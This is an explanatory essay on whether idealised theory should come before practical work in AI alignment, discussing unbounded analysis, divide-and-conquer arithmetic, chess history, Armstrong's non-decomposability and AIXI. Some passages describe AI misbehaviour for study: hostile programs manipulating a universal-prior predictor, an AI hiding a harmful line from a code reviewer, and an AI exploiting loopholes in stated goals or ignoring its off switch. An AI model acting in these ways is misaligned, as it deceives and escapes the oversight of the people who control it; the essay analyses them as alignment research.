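# Should idealised general theory come before practical solutions in AI alignment?

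## What theory-first and practice-first mean in alignment research

AI alignment is the task of getting an AI system to pursue what its designers or users intend, including when the system is more capable than they are. Developers build today's large models by training a neural network on examples and on ratings of its output, rather than programming the behaviour they want line by line, and then examine how it behaves. A network can do well on everything its developers checked and still behave differently elsewhere, and checking gets harder as people hand over work they cannot easily judge. Alignment research began well before such systems existed, mostly as mathematics and philosophy, and now includes much experimental work on trained models.

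Alignment researchers disagree about whether theory or practice should come first. On the theory-first view, researchers should solve an idealised, general version of the alignment problem before they look for practical solutions. An idealised problem deliberately changes some real conditions to make the problem easier to think about. On the practice-first view, researchers should start from existing systems, limits and tests.

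The best-known case for putting idealised theory first comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit in Berkeley, California. In 2015 Nate Soares, then its director, explained MIRI's approach by sorting the open problems of AI into two kinds. An *unbounded solution* is a fully specified program that would solve a problem given unlimited computing power, and a *bounded solution* is a program that solves it on computers people can build. Some problems have an unbounded solution but no bounded one. For others, researchers could not write a working program even for a computer the size of Jupiter. Chess had an unbounded solution in 1950, decades before a machine beat the world champion. Soares argued that alignment had no unbounded solution, and that people who cannot say how they would solve a problem by brute force are probably not ready to design the practical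 version.

Soares called testing essential but insufficient, and gave an example from 2002. Two researchers, Bird and Layzell, used a genetic algorithm (a program that breeds and selects candidate designs) to produce an oscillating circuit. The winning design used the tracks on the circuit board as a radio receiver and amplified a signal from a nearby computer. If they had tested their designs on a simulated board that left out radio reception, they would not have discovered that this could happen. Soares concluded that designers of smarter-than-human systems must understand why a search process produces only satisfactory solutions, as well as seeing it do so in tests. A practice-first researcher can use the same example to argue for practical work, since testing on a physical board near a computer exposed the problem. Practice-first researchers also reply that real constraints often narrow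 a problem and make it easier, in which case the fully general version is the wrong place to start.

### Useful, necessary, first in time

People arguing about whether theory should come before practice often conflate three claims: that theory is useful, that it is necessary, and that it should come first. Anything necessary is also useful, but otherwise the claims are independent, and people who agree on one regularly disagree on the next.

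Soares's favourite comparison is with probability theory. Nobody builds a perfect Bayesian reasoner, a system that updates every belief by the exact rules of probability, but designers still use those rules to work out where an algorithm that handles uncertainty will succeed and where it could fail. This is a decent argument that theory is useful but a much weaker one that it is necessary, because Soares grants that neural-network researchers could probably have got quite far without any formal probability theory, though with more trouble making their algorithms reliable.

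There is no agreement on usefulness either. *Agent foundations* is mathematical and philosophical research, aimed at alignment, on what agents, goals and reasoning are. In the comments on *what just happened a retrospective of ai alignment*, an early contributor to that research wrote that it has little to do with aligning the AIs now being developed. The commenter still loves doing it and finds it an extremely fun field of mathematics and philosophy.

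John Wentworth, who works on the theory of abstraction, states the claim of necessity in *Why Agent Foundations?*. He describes a cluster of researchers, himself included, who expect no substantive progress on alignment without "first solving" foundational questions, such as what it means for a chunk of the world to do optimisation and how an agent models a world bigger than itself. The word "first" adds a separate claim about order. Something can be necessary without coming first, as a roof is for a house. Conversely, it can make sense to begin with something dispensable if it is easy and might save effort later.

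Paul Christiano, a researcher who has worked on both theory and applied alignment, puts theory first when developing a single proposal, but not for the field as a whole. In *My research methodology* (2021) he says he is personally excited about "starting with theory", because with pen and paper he can move quickly until he has an algorithm that looks good on paper. Yet he wants the field to do theoretical and applied work in parallel. He thinks there is perhaps a 50% chance that no big theoretical insights are coming and that empirical work is all that matters. Experiments might also turn up facts that change how researchers think about alignment, or that make it easier, and he would rather have those facts early. Even if theory succeeds, he expects the applied effort to end up orders of magnitude larger.

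Each claim requires different evidence. A single case in which theory helped someone align a system would support the claim that theory is useful. Showing that theory is necessary is harder, because it requires an argument that the other routes to alignment fail. Whether theory should come first depends on how fast it progresses, how soon dangerous systems arrive, and what people could learn from experiments in the meantime.

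### Relaxed and strengthened problems

Idealising a problem can make it easier or harder to solve, and what a result on the idealised problem implies about the real one depends on which it does.

In computer science, the standard meaning of relaxing a problem is to remove some of its constraints, so that the feasible solutions of the relaxed problem include all those of the original (UC Riverside course page, *Relaxation*). Suppose a driver plans a route across a desert and ignores her fuel limit. If she finds that no road connects the two towns, no fuel planning will get her there, but if she finds a road, she may still run out of fuel halfway. In alignment, researchers most often remove the limit on computing power.

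A *strengthened problem* requires a solution that works in more cases than will actually arise. Such a solution would also solve the real problem, but a proof that none exists doesn't show that the real problem is unsolvable. For example, proving that no key can open every lock doesn't show that a particular door can't be opened. Christiano's *worst-case method* poses a strengthened problem because he accepts an alignment algorithm only if he can't think of any plausible story in which it fails badly, although only one story will actually happen.

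The rule is easiest to see with sets. Let R be the set of methods that solve the relaxed problem, P the set that solve the real problem, and S the set that solve the strengthened one. Then

S ⊆ P ⊆ R.

Any method that solves the real problem also solves a relaxed version of it, so if the relaxed version has no solution, neither does the real problem. But a method that solves the relaxed version may still fail on the real problem. Any method that solves a strengthened version also solves the real problem, though the real problem may have many good solutions even if the strengthened version has none.

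"Failure" here has to mean that no solution exists, not just that somebody tried and got stuck. In the 2020 discussion of *infinite data compute arguments in alignment*, Wentworth argues that a problem isn't shown to be hard when one particular algorithm with infinite data and computing power runs into trouble. He adds that a relaxed problem can never be harder than the original, so anyone who thinks it is harder has made a mistake. A proof that covers every method would be stronger evidence, and *From Barriers to Alignment to the First Formal Corrigibility Guarantees* attempts one. It models alignment as a communication problem, in which agents exchange messages until they approximately agree about a set of objectives, and proves lower bounds on the resources that any method in the model needs. These bounds also apply to real systems if the model is at least as permissive as reality.

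Theory-first writers often use the rule in a looser form, about what people currently know. According to the Alignment Forum's reference article on *unbounded analysis*, anyone who cannot solve a problem with infinite computing power certainly cannot solve it with less. This is true, because a solution that works with limited computing power would also work with unlimited computing power. But it only describes what people know now. They might still reach the idealised solution first and work down from it, or find a practical solution that also serves as the idealised one.

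The step from a solution of an idealised problem to one that works in practice is called *transfer*. Most of the risk in relaxing a problem lies in this step, and the same article warns that results from unrealistic set-ups may fail to generalise. The amount of risk depends on what the researcher removed. *Relaxation-Based Search, From Everyday Life To Unfamiliar Territory* describes someone planning a holiday visit to their parents, who ignores constraints that will be easy to satisfy, such as packing a bag, solves for the plane tickets, and then adjusts the plan to fit the rest. This planner drops only the easy constraints, whereas a limit on computing power may not be easy to put back. Alex Turner recommends relaxation to alignment researchers in *Problem relaxation as a tactic* (2020). He advises simplifying a great deal while keeping part of the difficulty in the problem, which fits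 both cases. He also says the tactic works badly on problems that nobody has posed well, such as free will.

Strengthened problems also have a weakness. A solution carries over to the real case only if the solver covered that case, so it can fail against a kind of difficulty the solver left out.

Many idealised problems both relax and strengthen the original. A researcher might grant unlimited computing power, which relaxes the problem, but also ask for a result that holds for every possible kind of agent, which strengthens it. Neither half of the rule then applies cleanly, because a success might depend on the computing power and a failure might be due to the generality. Other idealisations swap one condition for another, as when our driver practises on the map of a different town. What she learns may well help her, but it isn't logically guaranteed to.

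### Who works in which way

Alignment researchers use such varied methods partly because the system people worry about most, an AI far more capable than its overseers, does not exist yet. Scientists normally propose a model, derive a prediction and compare it with what they observe. Engineers build something, see how it breaks and fix it. Alignment researchers can do both with current models, but they then need a further argument that what they learned will hold for the later system, and a first failure with that system might leave no chance to try again. So they also borrow from fields that are used to gaining knowledge without an object to observe or test, above all theoretical computer science and philosophy. These different ways of producing knowledge are called epistemic strategies, and each has its own checks. Much of the disagreement between the theory-first and practice-first camps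 comes from judging work done under one strategy by the standards of another.

MIRI and the agent foundations researchers are the clearest theory-first group, though MIRI has since become pessimistic about its own research. Part of their motive is what Nanda's *An Introduction to the AI Alignment Landscape*, an old and unfinished draft, calls de-confusion: if researchers do not know what they mean by intelligence or values, work that builds on those concepts is unreliable, so clarifying them comes first. Altair's *Agent foundations* (2025) describes the daily work as reading mathematics books, pacing around and trying to prove theorems. He has never felt that he needed to run an experiment next, because he thinks current models do not display the phenomenon he wants to understand, though he accepts that other kinds of safety research can experiment on them. One reply to his essay objects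 that humans and today's somewhat agentic models can both be tested, and that a theory that explains nothing about either is unlikely to explain much about their successors.

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) took a different theoretical route. Christiano was a researcher there when Filan (2021) interviewed him. His worst-case method starts from the kinds of machine-learning algorithms people actually use and looks for ways they could go wrong. Vanessa Kosoy's learning-theoretic programme seeks a mathematical theory of agents based on computational learning theory, the branch of computer science that proves what an algorithm can learn, how fast and under which assumptions. Its aim of a general theory of agency brings it closer to MIRI, though its tools are closer to those of mainstream computer science.

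The large majority of alignment researchers work on trained models. In its review of technical AI safety for 2025, Arb Research estimated that more than 500 full-time equivalents work "in some sense" on what it calls iterative alignment, in which the post-training teams at most laboratories adjust a model by optimising its outputs. This is a rough figure from reviewers who spent about two hours on each entry. Others who work on trained models reverse-engineer the computations inside networks, build detectors for deception, or design safeguards meant to work even if the model is misaligned. The review also lists the assumptions needed for iterative alignment to be enough, including that progress is generally smooth and that the relevant capabilities are harder to achieve than alignment. Theory-first researchers would dispute most of these assumptions.

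Some theorists start from practice. The Alignment Project of the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) asks for learning theory about real training, such as which choices of optimiser or architecture tilt a network towards helpful behaviour and which towards deception. In its call for research, the project acknowledges a "significant gap" between typical training set-ups and the theoretical models of them. Researchers who take up that call are doing theory, and may well think it necessary, but they are trying to explain a training process that engineers already run.

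## The divide-and-conquer argument and what it assumes

The main reason for putting theory first is that a hard problem gets easier if you can cut it in two and finish one half before you touch the other. Nobody appears to have published this argument in full, or under the name "divide and conquer". Reconstructed from several writers, it goes like this:

1. The difficulty of alignment splits into a conceptual part (working out what would count as a solution) and a practical part (achieving it with the computing power, data and time people really have).
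2. Researchers can solve the conceptual part without having solved the practical part.
3. An answer to the conceptual part narrows the search for an answer to the practical part.

So researchers should do the conceptual part first.

The first premise comes from MIRI, which chose its open problems by asking what its researchers would still be unable to solve "even if the challenge were far simpler", for instance with lots of computing power and very simple goals. Whatever is still hard under those conditions is the conceptual part of the problem. The second premise comes from Donald Hobson's comment on Wentworth's *infinite data compute arguments in alignment*. Hobson thinks the reason to assume infinite computing power is less about which parts of the problem are hard than "which parts can be solved without a solution to the rest".

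Hobson also supplies much of the third premise. He expects most algorithms that are both efficient and comprehensible to tend towards some tidy behaviour as computing power grows without limit. If they do, an algorithm for an infinite computer is a good starting point for finite approximations, and it is often easier to find than an efficient one. Brute-force search, for example, is a simpler idea than backpropagation, the method developers use to work out how to adjust each weight in a neural network.

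Wentworth has a different reason for the third premise. Hard subproblems rule out most of the possible plans, so it makes sense to settle them early. Someone planning a drive from New York to Los Angeles picks the roads first and doesn't worry about petrol stations, because they are everywhere. With an electric car, the driver would have to plan the whole route around charging stations. Wentworth thinks computing power and data are like petrol stations, since both are growing fast, and concludes that researchers should look for whatever stays hard when both are plentiful.

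The theory-first argument only works for a subproblem that researchers can separate from the rest and whose answer matters to what comes next. A hard subproblem might be impossible to separate, and one that is easy to separate might be trivial. A candidate would be designing an aligned AI around Solomonoff induction, an ideal method of prediction that weighs every computable hypothesis and needs unlimited computing power. Researchers could then ask whether deep learning predicts well enough to replace Solomonoff induction in that design.

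### Merge sort and the order of work

Merge sort is the textbook example of divide and conquer in computer science. To sort 1,000 names, the program splits the list in half, sorts each half by the same method, and merges the sorted halves by repeatedly taking whichever of the two front names comes first alphabetically. Comparing every name with every other would take 499,500 comparisons, while merge sort never needs more than 8,977. It needs so few because it can sort each half without looking at the other, and because the final merge takes at most 999 comparisons.

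Programmers divide large systems for a similar reason. According to ACCU's *Enodo, Divide et Impera*, a system with n parts can have up to n(n−1)/2 interactions between them, or 190 for 20 parts. Two groups of ten joined by a single link have at most 91. But if every part in one group still has to work with every part in the other, dividing the system does not lower the maximum of 190.

The theory-first argument is more like deciding where to go and then planning the route than like merge sort. In merge sort, the two halves of a list can be sorted in either order or at the same time, so a true divide-and-conquer argument would give no reason to put theory first. The theory-first argument relies on the practical part depending on the conceptual part, which it does because nobody can implement a concept they don't have yet. Merging two sorted halves also takes little work, whereas transfer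 may take more work than everything before it.

### Counting the search

Some simple arithmetic shows how much the division could save. Suppose an aligned AI needs the right concept, out of 1,000 candidates, and the right implementation, out of another 1,000, and only one combination works. Trying every combination takes up to 1,000,000 trials. Someone who can test concepts on their own first runs 1,000 concept tests, and then tries 1,000 implementations for each of the k concepts that survive. That comes to

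1,000 + 1,000k

trials. If one concept survives, the total is 2,000, which is a five-hundredth of the joint search. If 500 survive, it is 501,000, which only halves the work. If 999 survive, there is no saving at all.

So the third premise has to mean that theory rules out nearly all designs, not just that it narrows the search a bit. "An aligned AI does what its users intend" is a good concept, but it rules out hardly any designs.

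The sum also assumes that a concept test takes no more work than a practical trial. In alignment, assessing a concept might take years of mathematics, while an experiment might take an afternoon. If each concept test takes as much work as 500 trials, the total is back up to 501,000 even with a single survivor.

The arithmetic also gives no reason to start with concepts rather than implementations. Someone who tested the implementations first, and found that only ten would run on real hardware, would need 1,000 + 10,000 = 11,000 trials. A practice-first researcher can therefore use the same arithmetic, provided implementations can be tested without a concept. They clearly can be tested that way for speed and memory, but it's less clear that they can be for alignment, because the testers would have to know what they were testing for.

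The saving is also this large only if working combinations are rare. If 1,000 of the million combinations worked, a person trying them at random would find one after about 1,000 attempts on average and would have little use for a theory. I suspect much of the disagreement between the two camps is about how many combinations work, which nobody knows.

The idealised test could also reject the one concept that would have worked. The searcher then spends 2,000 trials on the wrong survivor and has to go back through the other 999 concepts, for a total of 1,001,000 trials. The test can still be worth the risk. If it makes this mistake one time in ten, the average search takes 101,900 trials, about a tenth of the joint search. But that assumes the searcher notices the mistake and has time to go back. A researcher whose favourite concept keeps failing may well decide that it just needs a cleverer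 implementation.

A pure relaxation never rules out a method that works in practice. An idealised test can do so only if it adds a requirement, such as success at every scale. In the discussion of *infinite data compute arguments in alignment*, John Maxwell mentions failures that do not appear in existing algorithms but are expected in the limit of more data and computing power. He thinks it is unclear how much to worry about them. If they are quirks of one idealised algorithm, a researcher who rejects a concept because of them could be rejecting one that would work on any computer people will ever build.

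### Chess from Poe to Deep Blue

Theory-first writers like to illustrate the argument with chess, where both the conceptual part and the practical part now have answers.

In 1836 Edgar Allan Poe wrote an essay about the Mechanical Turk, a supposed chess-playing automaton. He argued, correctly, that a man was hidden inside, but also that no machine could play chess at all. Poe knew of Charles Babbage's calculating machine and understood that wheels and gears can do arithmetic because each step follows necessarily from the one before. In chess, he argued, no move follows necessarily from the position, and the opponent is free to do anything. He concluded that the Turk's play was "regulated by mind, and by nothing else", and believed this could be proved mathematically.

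He correctly identified the real difficulty, which is the number of ways a game can branch, but he wrongly thought it was insurmountable. He lacked the idea of search. A machine doesn't have to predict its opponent's moves if it can go through every move the opponent might make.

By 1950, after Alan Turing, Alonzo Church and others had worked out what computation is, Claude Shannon could describe a procedure for playing perfect chess. The machine follows every legal continuation to the end of the game and marks each final position as a win, a draw or a loss. It then works backwards, assuming that each side always picks the move that is best for itself. The procedure eventually finishes, because fifty moves without a capture or a pawn move make a draw. But Shannon put the number of continuations at around 10^120, so no computer will ever get through them. In the same paper, he suggested that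 a real machine might instead look a few moves ahead and judge the resulting position by, for example, counting the pieces. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997.

Shannon's ideal gave later programmers a standard for judging shortcuts, the best known of which is alpha-beta pruning. Suppose White has fully examined one move and knows that it secures a position worth 3 points. White starts on a second move and immediately finds a Black reply that holds White to 1 point. The second move is then worth at most 1, so White can skip Black's other replies. Alpha-beta applies this reasoning throughout the search. Because it only skips positions that cannot change the result, it provably returns the same value as a full search to the same depth.

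The savings are large. With 35 legal moves in every position and a search four moves deep (two by each side), a full search has to score 35⁴ = 1,500,625 final positions. If alpha-beta examines the best moves first, it scores only

35² + 35² − 1 = 2,449.

Alpha-beta pruning saves nothing if it examines the moves in the worst order. The proof guarantees only that its result agrees with that of a full four-move search, which might play very bad chess.

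All three premises hold here. Shannon could state the procedure without a machine that could run it, and the procedure showed programmers what a safe shortcut had to preserve. But most of the 47 years went on problems that the procedure did little to solve. A search to the end of the game never has to evaluate an unfinished position, but a program that stops after a few moves does, and programmers had to work out for themselves how much to count for a bishop or against an exposed king. They also had to work out which moves to examine first, since alpha-beta's whole reduction in search depends on that order. And they had to decide when the program should stop, because one that stops halfway through an exchange of queens scores the position as if one side had simply won a queen. Hardware mattered too, and Deep Blue used purpose-built chips to examine about 200 million positions a second.

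Counting pieces in chess was one of the most useful ideas available on real machines, but it would have failed a strict idealised test. It is wrong as a rule for perfect play, since players sometimes win by giving up their queen, and a machine with unlimited computing power would not need it.

Practice might also have cleared up Poe's confusion. If he had tried to build gears to distinguish legal moves from illegal ones, and then gears to choose among the legal ones, he might have stumbled on search. In 1912 the Spanish engineer Leonardo Torres Quevedo, without a general procedure for chess, built a machine that followed fixed rules to win the endgame of king and rook against king. But his machine couldn't play the rest of the game, and it's hard to see how adding endgames one by one would have led to Deep Blue.

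Chess differs from alignment in a way that matters a lot for the first premise, because the rules of chess define the goal. Poe knew exactly what winning was and lacked only a method, while alignment researchers lack both a method and an agreed specification of the goal. A theory-first researcher can reasonably say that this makes conceptual work more important in alignment than it was in chess, since trial and error works best when people can recognise success. But it also makes chess weaker evidence that researchers can settle the concepts on paper, because Poe did not have to work out the goal.

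### Narrowing by ruling things out

Shannon gave programmers something to approximate. Conceptual work can also narrow the search by showing what won't work. One current alignment programme, set out in *Alignment ILIAD 2025* (2025), is to first study the intrinsic complexity of alignment in a general framework, then identify barriers that arise even in the best case, and finally develop practical strategies that avoid them. The lower bounds in *From Barriers to Alignment to the First Formal Corrigibility* belong to the second step.

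How far such bounds narrow the practical search depends on facts outside the framework, as an exchange in the comments on that work shows. One participant suggested that once developers have pretrained a model on a huge amount of text, they only need to give it a short pointer to what they want. The reply was that this doesn't evade the bound, because constructing the pointer already means resolving the same ambiguity during pretraining, and the bound applies at whatever stage developers supply the information. The first participant accepted this, but pointed out that 30 trillion tokens (fragments of words) come to roughly 10^15 bits, more than the network can store, and that some bits are much easier to obtain than others in practice.

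I think both sides of that exchange are right. The theorem sets a minimum number of bits, and no strategy can work with fewer. But if pretraining supplies most of those bits with little extra effort, the theorem barely changes the practical options. Finding out whether it does requires studying actual training.

### Armstrong's objection

The argument so far assumes that alignment can be divided into simpler problems. Stuart Armstrong has looked for ways to divide it for years and now thinks that it probably can't be done, at least not without value generalisation. By this he means extending a goal sensibly to situations where the concepts in it no longer fit. He calls the claim non-decomposability, and it is central to his *Value generalisation Theory of Change* (Armstrong, 2026).

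"Prevent human suffering" is a meaningful instruction today, but it becomes much less clear in a world with uploaded minds, hive minds or mixtures of humans and language models. Nobody can now write a definition that covers every such case. Armstrong expects an AI that optimises hard to seek out these cases, because there it can score well on the stated goal without doing what people wanted. Any safety method relies on assumptions that held in the situation its designers imagined. Those assumptions fail once the AI leaves that situation, so the designers still need the AI to generalise well.

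*Value generalisation Theory of Change* gives an example in which one seemingly modest piece of the problem ends up involving most of what people care about. Suppose designers ask only that the AI rely on the uncoerced feedback of a reliably informed human. The expected positions of all future atoms would be accurate information but would mean nothing to anyone, so the AI has to summarise, and it has to decide whether to mention things like the suffering of insects. Coercion is no easier to define. If your child would die unless you acted at once, you would want the AI to tell you so, even with no time to explain. But you wouldn't want the AI to have created the danger, or to have let it develop when it could have stopped it.

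Armstrong grants that some divisions work, but he thinks they sacrifice too much. An AI that is sealed off and allowed only to answer questions is safe for very narrow questions. An AI built to have little impact can do only specific tasks, set up in specific ways. An AI that is indifferent to being switched off won't deliberately stop anyone from pressing the off button, but it won't protect the button either, and might melt it down to make a coin. To get an AI that respects the button's purpose, its designers would need it to generalise from that purpose, which again requires solving the whole alignment problem.

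This is decent evidence, since he worked on many of these methods himself and had good reason to want them to succeed. It isn't proof, because there may be a better way to divide the problem that nobody has tried. His examples also divide alignment by safety property, such as feedback or the off switch, whereas the theory-first argument divides it into an idealised problem and a practical one. A researcher could accept everything he says about feedback and off switches and still try to solve the whole problem in idealised form before any of it in practice.

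But his reasoning is also a problem for that division. He thinks that defining "informed human feedback" across all possible futures would essentially involve solving alignment. If so, separating the conceptual part from the practical part leaves a conceptual problem almost as hard as the whole. He also expects formal solutions to be fragile, because they stay rigorous only as long as their definitions keep the same meaning in the world.

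On one point Armstrong is closer to the theory-first camp than to its critics. He thinks that an AI with infinite computation and observation could learn to generalise about facts, but that generalising values involves moral choices, which observation alone doesn't settle. Something hard would therefore remain even with unlimited computing power, much as MIRI supposes. His own plan divides value generalisation into steps. The AI must first recognise that it has left familiar territory in a way that matters for values, then work out which features to use there, and then reach a good decision. He admits that treating all this as a single problem is a judgement call, and proposes to test it by seeing whether the framework succeeds quickly or "falls apart into disparate disconnected problems". The second outcome would be bad for his framework but would favour a divide-and-conquer approach.

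A milder doubt concerns which pieces to choose. One commenter on Arbital's *Don't try to solve the entire alignment problem* doubted this advice because many plausible attacks on alignment look more like "solving everything at once" than like work on a subproblem. One of the commenter's examples was inverse reinforcement learning, in which a system infers what people want from how they behave. Someone working on it has to deal with what people value, how to learn it and how to act on it in one design. It may be too early to settle on the pieces, because it's often hard to know where a problem divides until you have spent a long time on it.

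### Dividing by situation

Some alignment researchers still want to divide the work, but they want to divide up a set of concrete alignment problems instead of splitting one abstract problem, such as aligning any powerful system with human values, into components. Each concrete problem is to find a training method that produces a particular good behaviour in a particular situation. On this approach, people should talk about the alignment problems, in the plural.

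A familiar way to split alignment by component is into outer alignment, which means choosing a training objective that captures what the designers want, and inner alignment, which means getting the trained system to pursue that objective. One complaint is that the boundary between them depends on how you describe the system. If you wrap a dangerous AI in a harmless outer program and call the whole package "the AI", any failure counts as an inner one, though the danger has not changed.

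Christiano splits the problem by situation, into low-stakes and high-stakes settings. In a low-stakes setting, no single decision does much damage, so developers can keep correcting the system as its mistakes show up. In a high-stakes setting, one bad decision could be catastrophic, so developers have to prevent it. Developers with a good method for each setting could combine the two methods.

Dividing the problem this way keeps the values, training and deployment in each concrete problem together, so it doesn't break the connections that worry Armstrong. It also lets researchers make more assumptions. A critic can nearly always object to a fully general method by saying that a sufficiently capable AI would predict and counter it. That objection is much weaker once the problem specifies what the AI can do and where people are using it. The research can still be just as mathematical, and ARC's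 theoretical work is somewhat like this.

Dividing the problem this way makes the solutions less general. Together they are enough only if the listed situations cover everything that happens and developers can tell which situation they are in. For an AI in an unfamiliar world, that second condition is very close to the first step of Armstrong's plan. Some people also doubt that low-stakes settings exist for highly capable systems, since switching one on might be catastrophic. If they are right, the distinction could still help researchers think, but they couldn't safely deploy a system by relying on the low-stakes solution.

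Whether to divide by situation depends mostly on how similar the concrete problems are. If all very capable systems share some deep structure that makes them hard to align, the same obstacle will turn up in every situation, and studying it once, in general form, would be more efficient. If capable systems differ a lot depending on how people train them, a general theory will leave out details that the solutions depend on. In that case, developers should be able to align some fairly modest systems long before anyone has a general account of how minds work. They might then deploy many such systems without understanding how an economy of them would behave.

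## Solving the problem with the limits removed

Researchers who want to settle the conceptual part of alignment before the practical part need a way to tell whether they have succeeded. The usual method, unbounded analysis, is to try to write an unbounded solution, or at least pseudocode for one, which is a rough sketch of the program. If they can't say what the missing lines should do, they are confused about what the program has to do.

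Suppose a philosopher writes a paper on chess in which the ideal program always picks the move with the greatest "ideal goodness", and gives this quantity a Greek letter. The paper looks rigorous. A programmer implementing it writes the code that displays the board, fills in random numbers for the goodness of each move, and discovers only at the end that nobody has said how to compute it. Trying to write pseudocode would have revealed the gap in an afternoon. Shannon's search to the end of the game can be written out in pseudocode without such a gap.

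A researcher who gets stuck tries to state exactly which part of the program they can't write, and looks for the simplest version of the problem that still contains it. If they finish the program but learn nothing from it, they have to say what is wrong with it and make fixing that a new requirement.

Nobody can run a solution that requires unlimited computing power, so mistakes that a test would quickly catch can go unnoticed for years. Researchers also tend to make other simplifying assumptions, such as a world with known rules or an agent that never changes, and the result may depend on those rather than on the computing power.

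The method is also not worth using on every problem. Engineers already have working code for self-driving cars, so they would learn little from a theory of perfect driving on an infinite flat plane. Someone who thinks current language models need only a few adjustments to be safe will likewise expect to learn little from unbounded analysis of alignment.

Being stuck also doesn't always show deep confusion about a problem. Nobody can write down rules that pick out photographs of cats, but given unlimited computing power and a large pile of labelled photographs, a program could try every possible classifier, starting with the simplest, and keep the first one that fits. The result of the test therefore depends on what the researcher may use besides computing power. In alignment, it isn't clear what the equivalent of the labelled photographs would be.

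### Free prediction and the malign prior

In *infinite data compute arguments in alignment*, Wentworth looks for the problems that stay hard when data and computing power are plentiful. He concludes that accurate prediction would then be easy, since a machine could update on detailed models of physics or approximate Solomonoff induction. So he asks what would still go wrong if an AI modelled the world in this way.

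He compares this with commercial data science. Once a data scientist has turned a client's problem into a prediction problem, they can try algorithms until one works. Most of the effort goes into framing the problem that way and collecting the data. In alignment, a developer with a perfect predictor could find out exactly how a human would rate any answer, but would still not know whether the answer was true or whether the rater had missed something, and more computing power wouldn't settle either question.

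Maxwell's example of a failure that appears only in the limit is the malign universal prior. *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* (Xu, 2020) describes the universal prior, the starting point of Solomonoff induction, as a way to assign a probability to any string of symbols by taking every program that outputs strings and giving shorter programs more weight. In the usual version, a program of ℓ bits gets weight 2^(−ℓ), so each extra bit halves its weight. The predictor discards programs whose output doesn't match the data so far, then combines the predictions of the rest according to their weights.

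Paul Christiano argued in 2016 that hostile beings may manipulate some of the programs that contribute to the universal prior's predictions. A fairly short program can specify the laws of a universe and run it, and some such universes would produce intelligent beings. These beings might work out that people elsewhere use the universal prior for important predictions. They could then arrange some conspicuous part of their own world so that a program that reads it outputs exactly what those people have observed so far, and change the output to serve their own ends when a prediction matters.

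*Some problems with making induction benign, and approaches to them* describes a case where a prediction would matter a lot. People feed a predictor a stream of bits from a sensor and ask it to predict the next ones, which a human in a sealed room will produce after thinking for a year. An accurate prediction gives them the result of that year's thought straight away, but if a hostile program dominates the vote, they get whatever its inhabitants want them to read.

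Suppose the honest program is 500 bits long and the hostile one is 490. Both fit all the past data, so the evidence doesn't favour either, but the hostile program has 2^10 = 1,024 times the weight because it is 10 bits shorter. If the hostile program were 510 bits long, the honest one would have 1,024 times the weight. So the argument depends on whether describing a universe, and where to look in it, takes fewer bits than describing the data honestly, and nobody has calculated that.

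Not everyone accepts the argument. Wyeth (2025), in *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument*, recalls thinking that the universal prior was reasoning correctly. On that view, if the prior gives serious weight to being inside a simulation whose owners will interfere, we should too, and nobody has attacked anything. He later changed his mind somewhat. *am i confused about the malign universal prior argument* is also sceptical, and holds that the argument needs a gap between the computing power required to use the prior and that required to understand it well enough to manipulate it. One reply to it agrees that the hostile program has to run a more efficient algorithm than the predictor that contains it, but points out that algorithms for the same task nearly always differ in efficiency.

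Wentworth replied to Maxwell that a designer with unlimited computing power doesn't have to use it. So if avoiding Solomonoff induction solves the problem, the problem is easy with unlimited computing power, just as it is in practice.

Wentworth is right about the logic, but the reply weakens one of his assumptions. He had treated prediction as solved because Solomonoff induction, or something close to it, would supply it. If designers have to avoid Solomonoff induction because it is dangerous, they need another ideal predictor before they can call prediction solved. His question is still a good way to find candidates for the hard part of alignment, but researchers also need to check whether a different design would avoid each one.

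### Whose computing power?

Assuming unlimited computing power can make the problem easier or harder, depending on what the assumption means. The problem gets easier if the designer may use as much computing power as they like, since they can leave any of it unused. But if the assumption means that the AI they have to control may be arbitrarily capable, the problem gets harder, because their method has to handle more cases.

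A problem can be labelled (d, c), where d is the designer's computing power and the method must work for every AI of capability up to c. A method that solves (d, c) also solves any problem with a larger d and a smaller c. In the realistic problem, both values are finite. Making d infinite makes the problem easier, so a proof that (∞, c) is impossible to solve would show that the realistic problem is too. Making c infinite makes the problem harder, so a method that solves (d, ∞) would also solve the realistic problem. Making both infinite makes the problem easier in one respect and harder in the other, so neither success nor failure on (∞, ∞) implies anything about the realistic problem.

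Suppose an AI hides one harmful line in a program of n lines, and a reviewer can read k lines before someone runs it. The reviewer is certain to find the harmful line only if k is at least n, so with k = 300 and n = 1,000 they may miss it. An infinitely fast reviewer would always find it, but that doesn't help a reviewer who can read only 300 lines. If the AI can write and the reviewer can read without limit, the result depends on how fast the reviewer reads relative to how fast the AI writes. A reviewer who reads two lines for every line the AI writes will always find the harmful line, but at half the AI's speed they may miss it however long the program gets.

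The two meanings are easy to confuse in alignment because the program the designer writes is the AI, so the same computing power can be counted as the designer's or the AI's. Wentworth's reply to Maxwell draws a helpful distinction. Computing power relaxes the problem if the designer can choose not to use it, but not if the AI has it whatever the designer does.

Assuming that the AI has unlimited power makes the problem harder only if the method must also work for weaker AIs. A very capable AI might be safer in some ways, since it wouldn't knock over a vase by accident. An argument that considers only an infinitely capable AI therefore addresses a different problem, and a method that works for that AI could fail on a clumsy robot.

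Some results proved for unlimited agents also apply to limited ones. Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, points out that his lower bounds for alignment hold even for agents with unlimited computing power. The agents in his model are trying to agree, so extra computing power can only help them, and the barrier these bounds establish also applies to weaker agents in the same model. Because the barrier appears when there are too many objectives, he concludes that designers should settle on a small set of values.

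### AIXI

The best-known unbounded program in AI is AIXI, which Marcus Hutter proposed as an ideal agent for an unknown world. At each step t the agent takes an action aₜ and receives an observation oₜ and a reward rₜ. Write xₜ for the observation and reward together. For a possible history up to some final step m, add up the weights of all the programs that would produce it in response to the agent's actions:

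w = Σ 2^(−ℓ(q)), over every program q that outputs x₁…xₘ when given a₁…aₘ.

At step k, AIXI then chooses

aₖ = arg max(aₖ) Σ(xₖ) max(aₖ₊₁) Σ(xₖ₊₁) … max(aₘ) Σ(xₘ) (rₖ + … + rₘ) · w.

AIXI considers every computable world that fits its experience so far and gives simpler worlds more weight. It works out the best plan, including how it would respond to whatever it sees along the way, and takes the first action of that plan. Then it observes the result and repeats the calculation.

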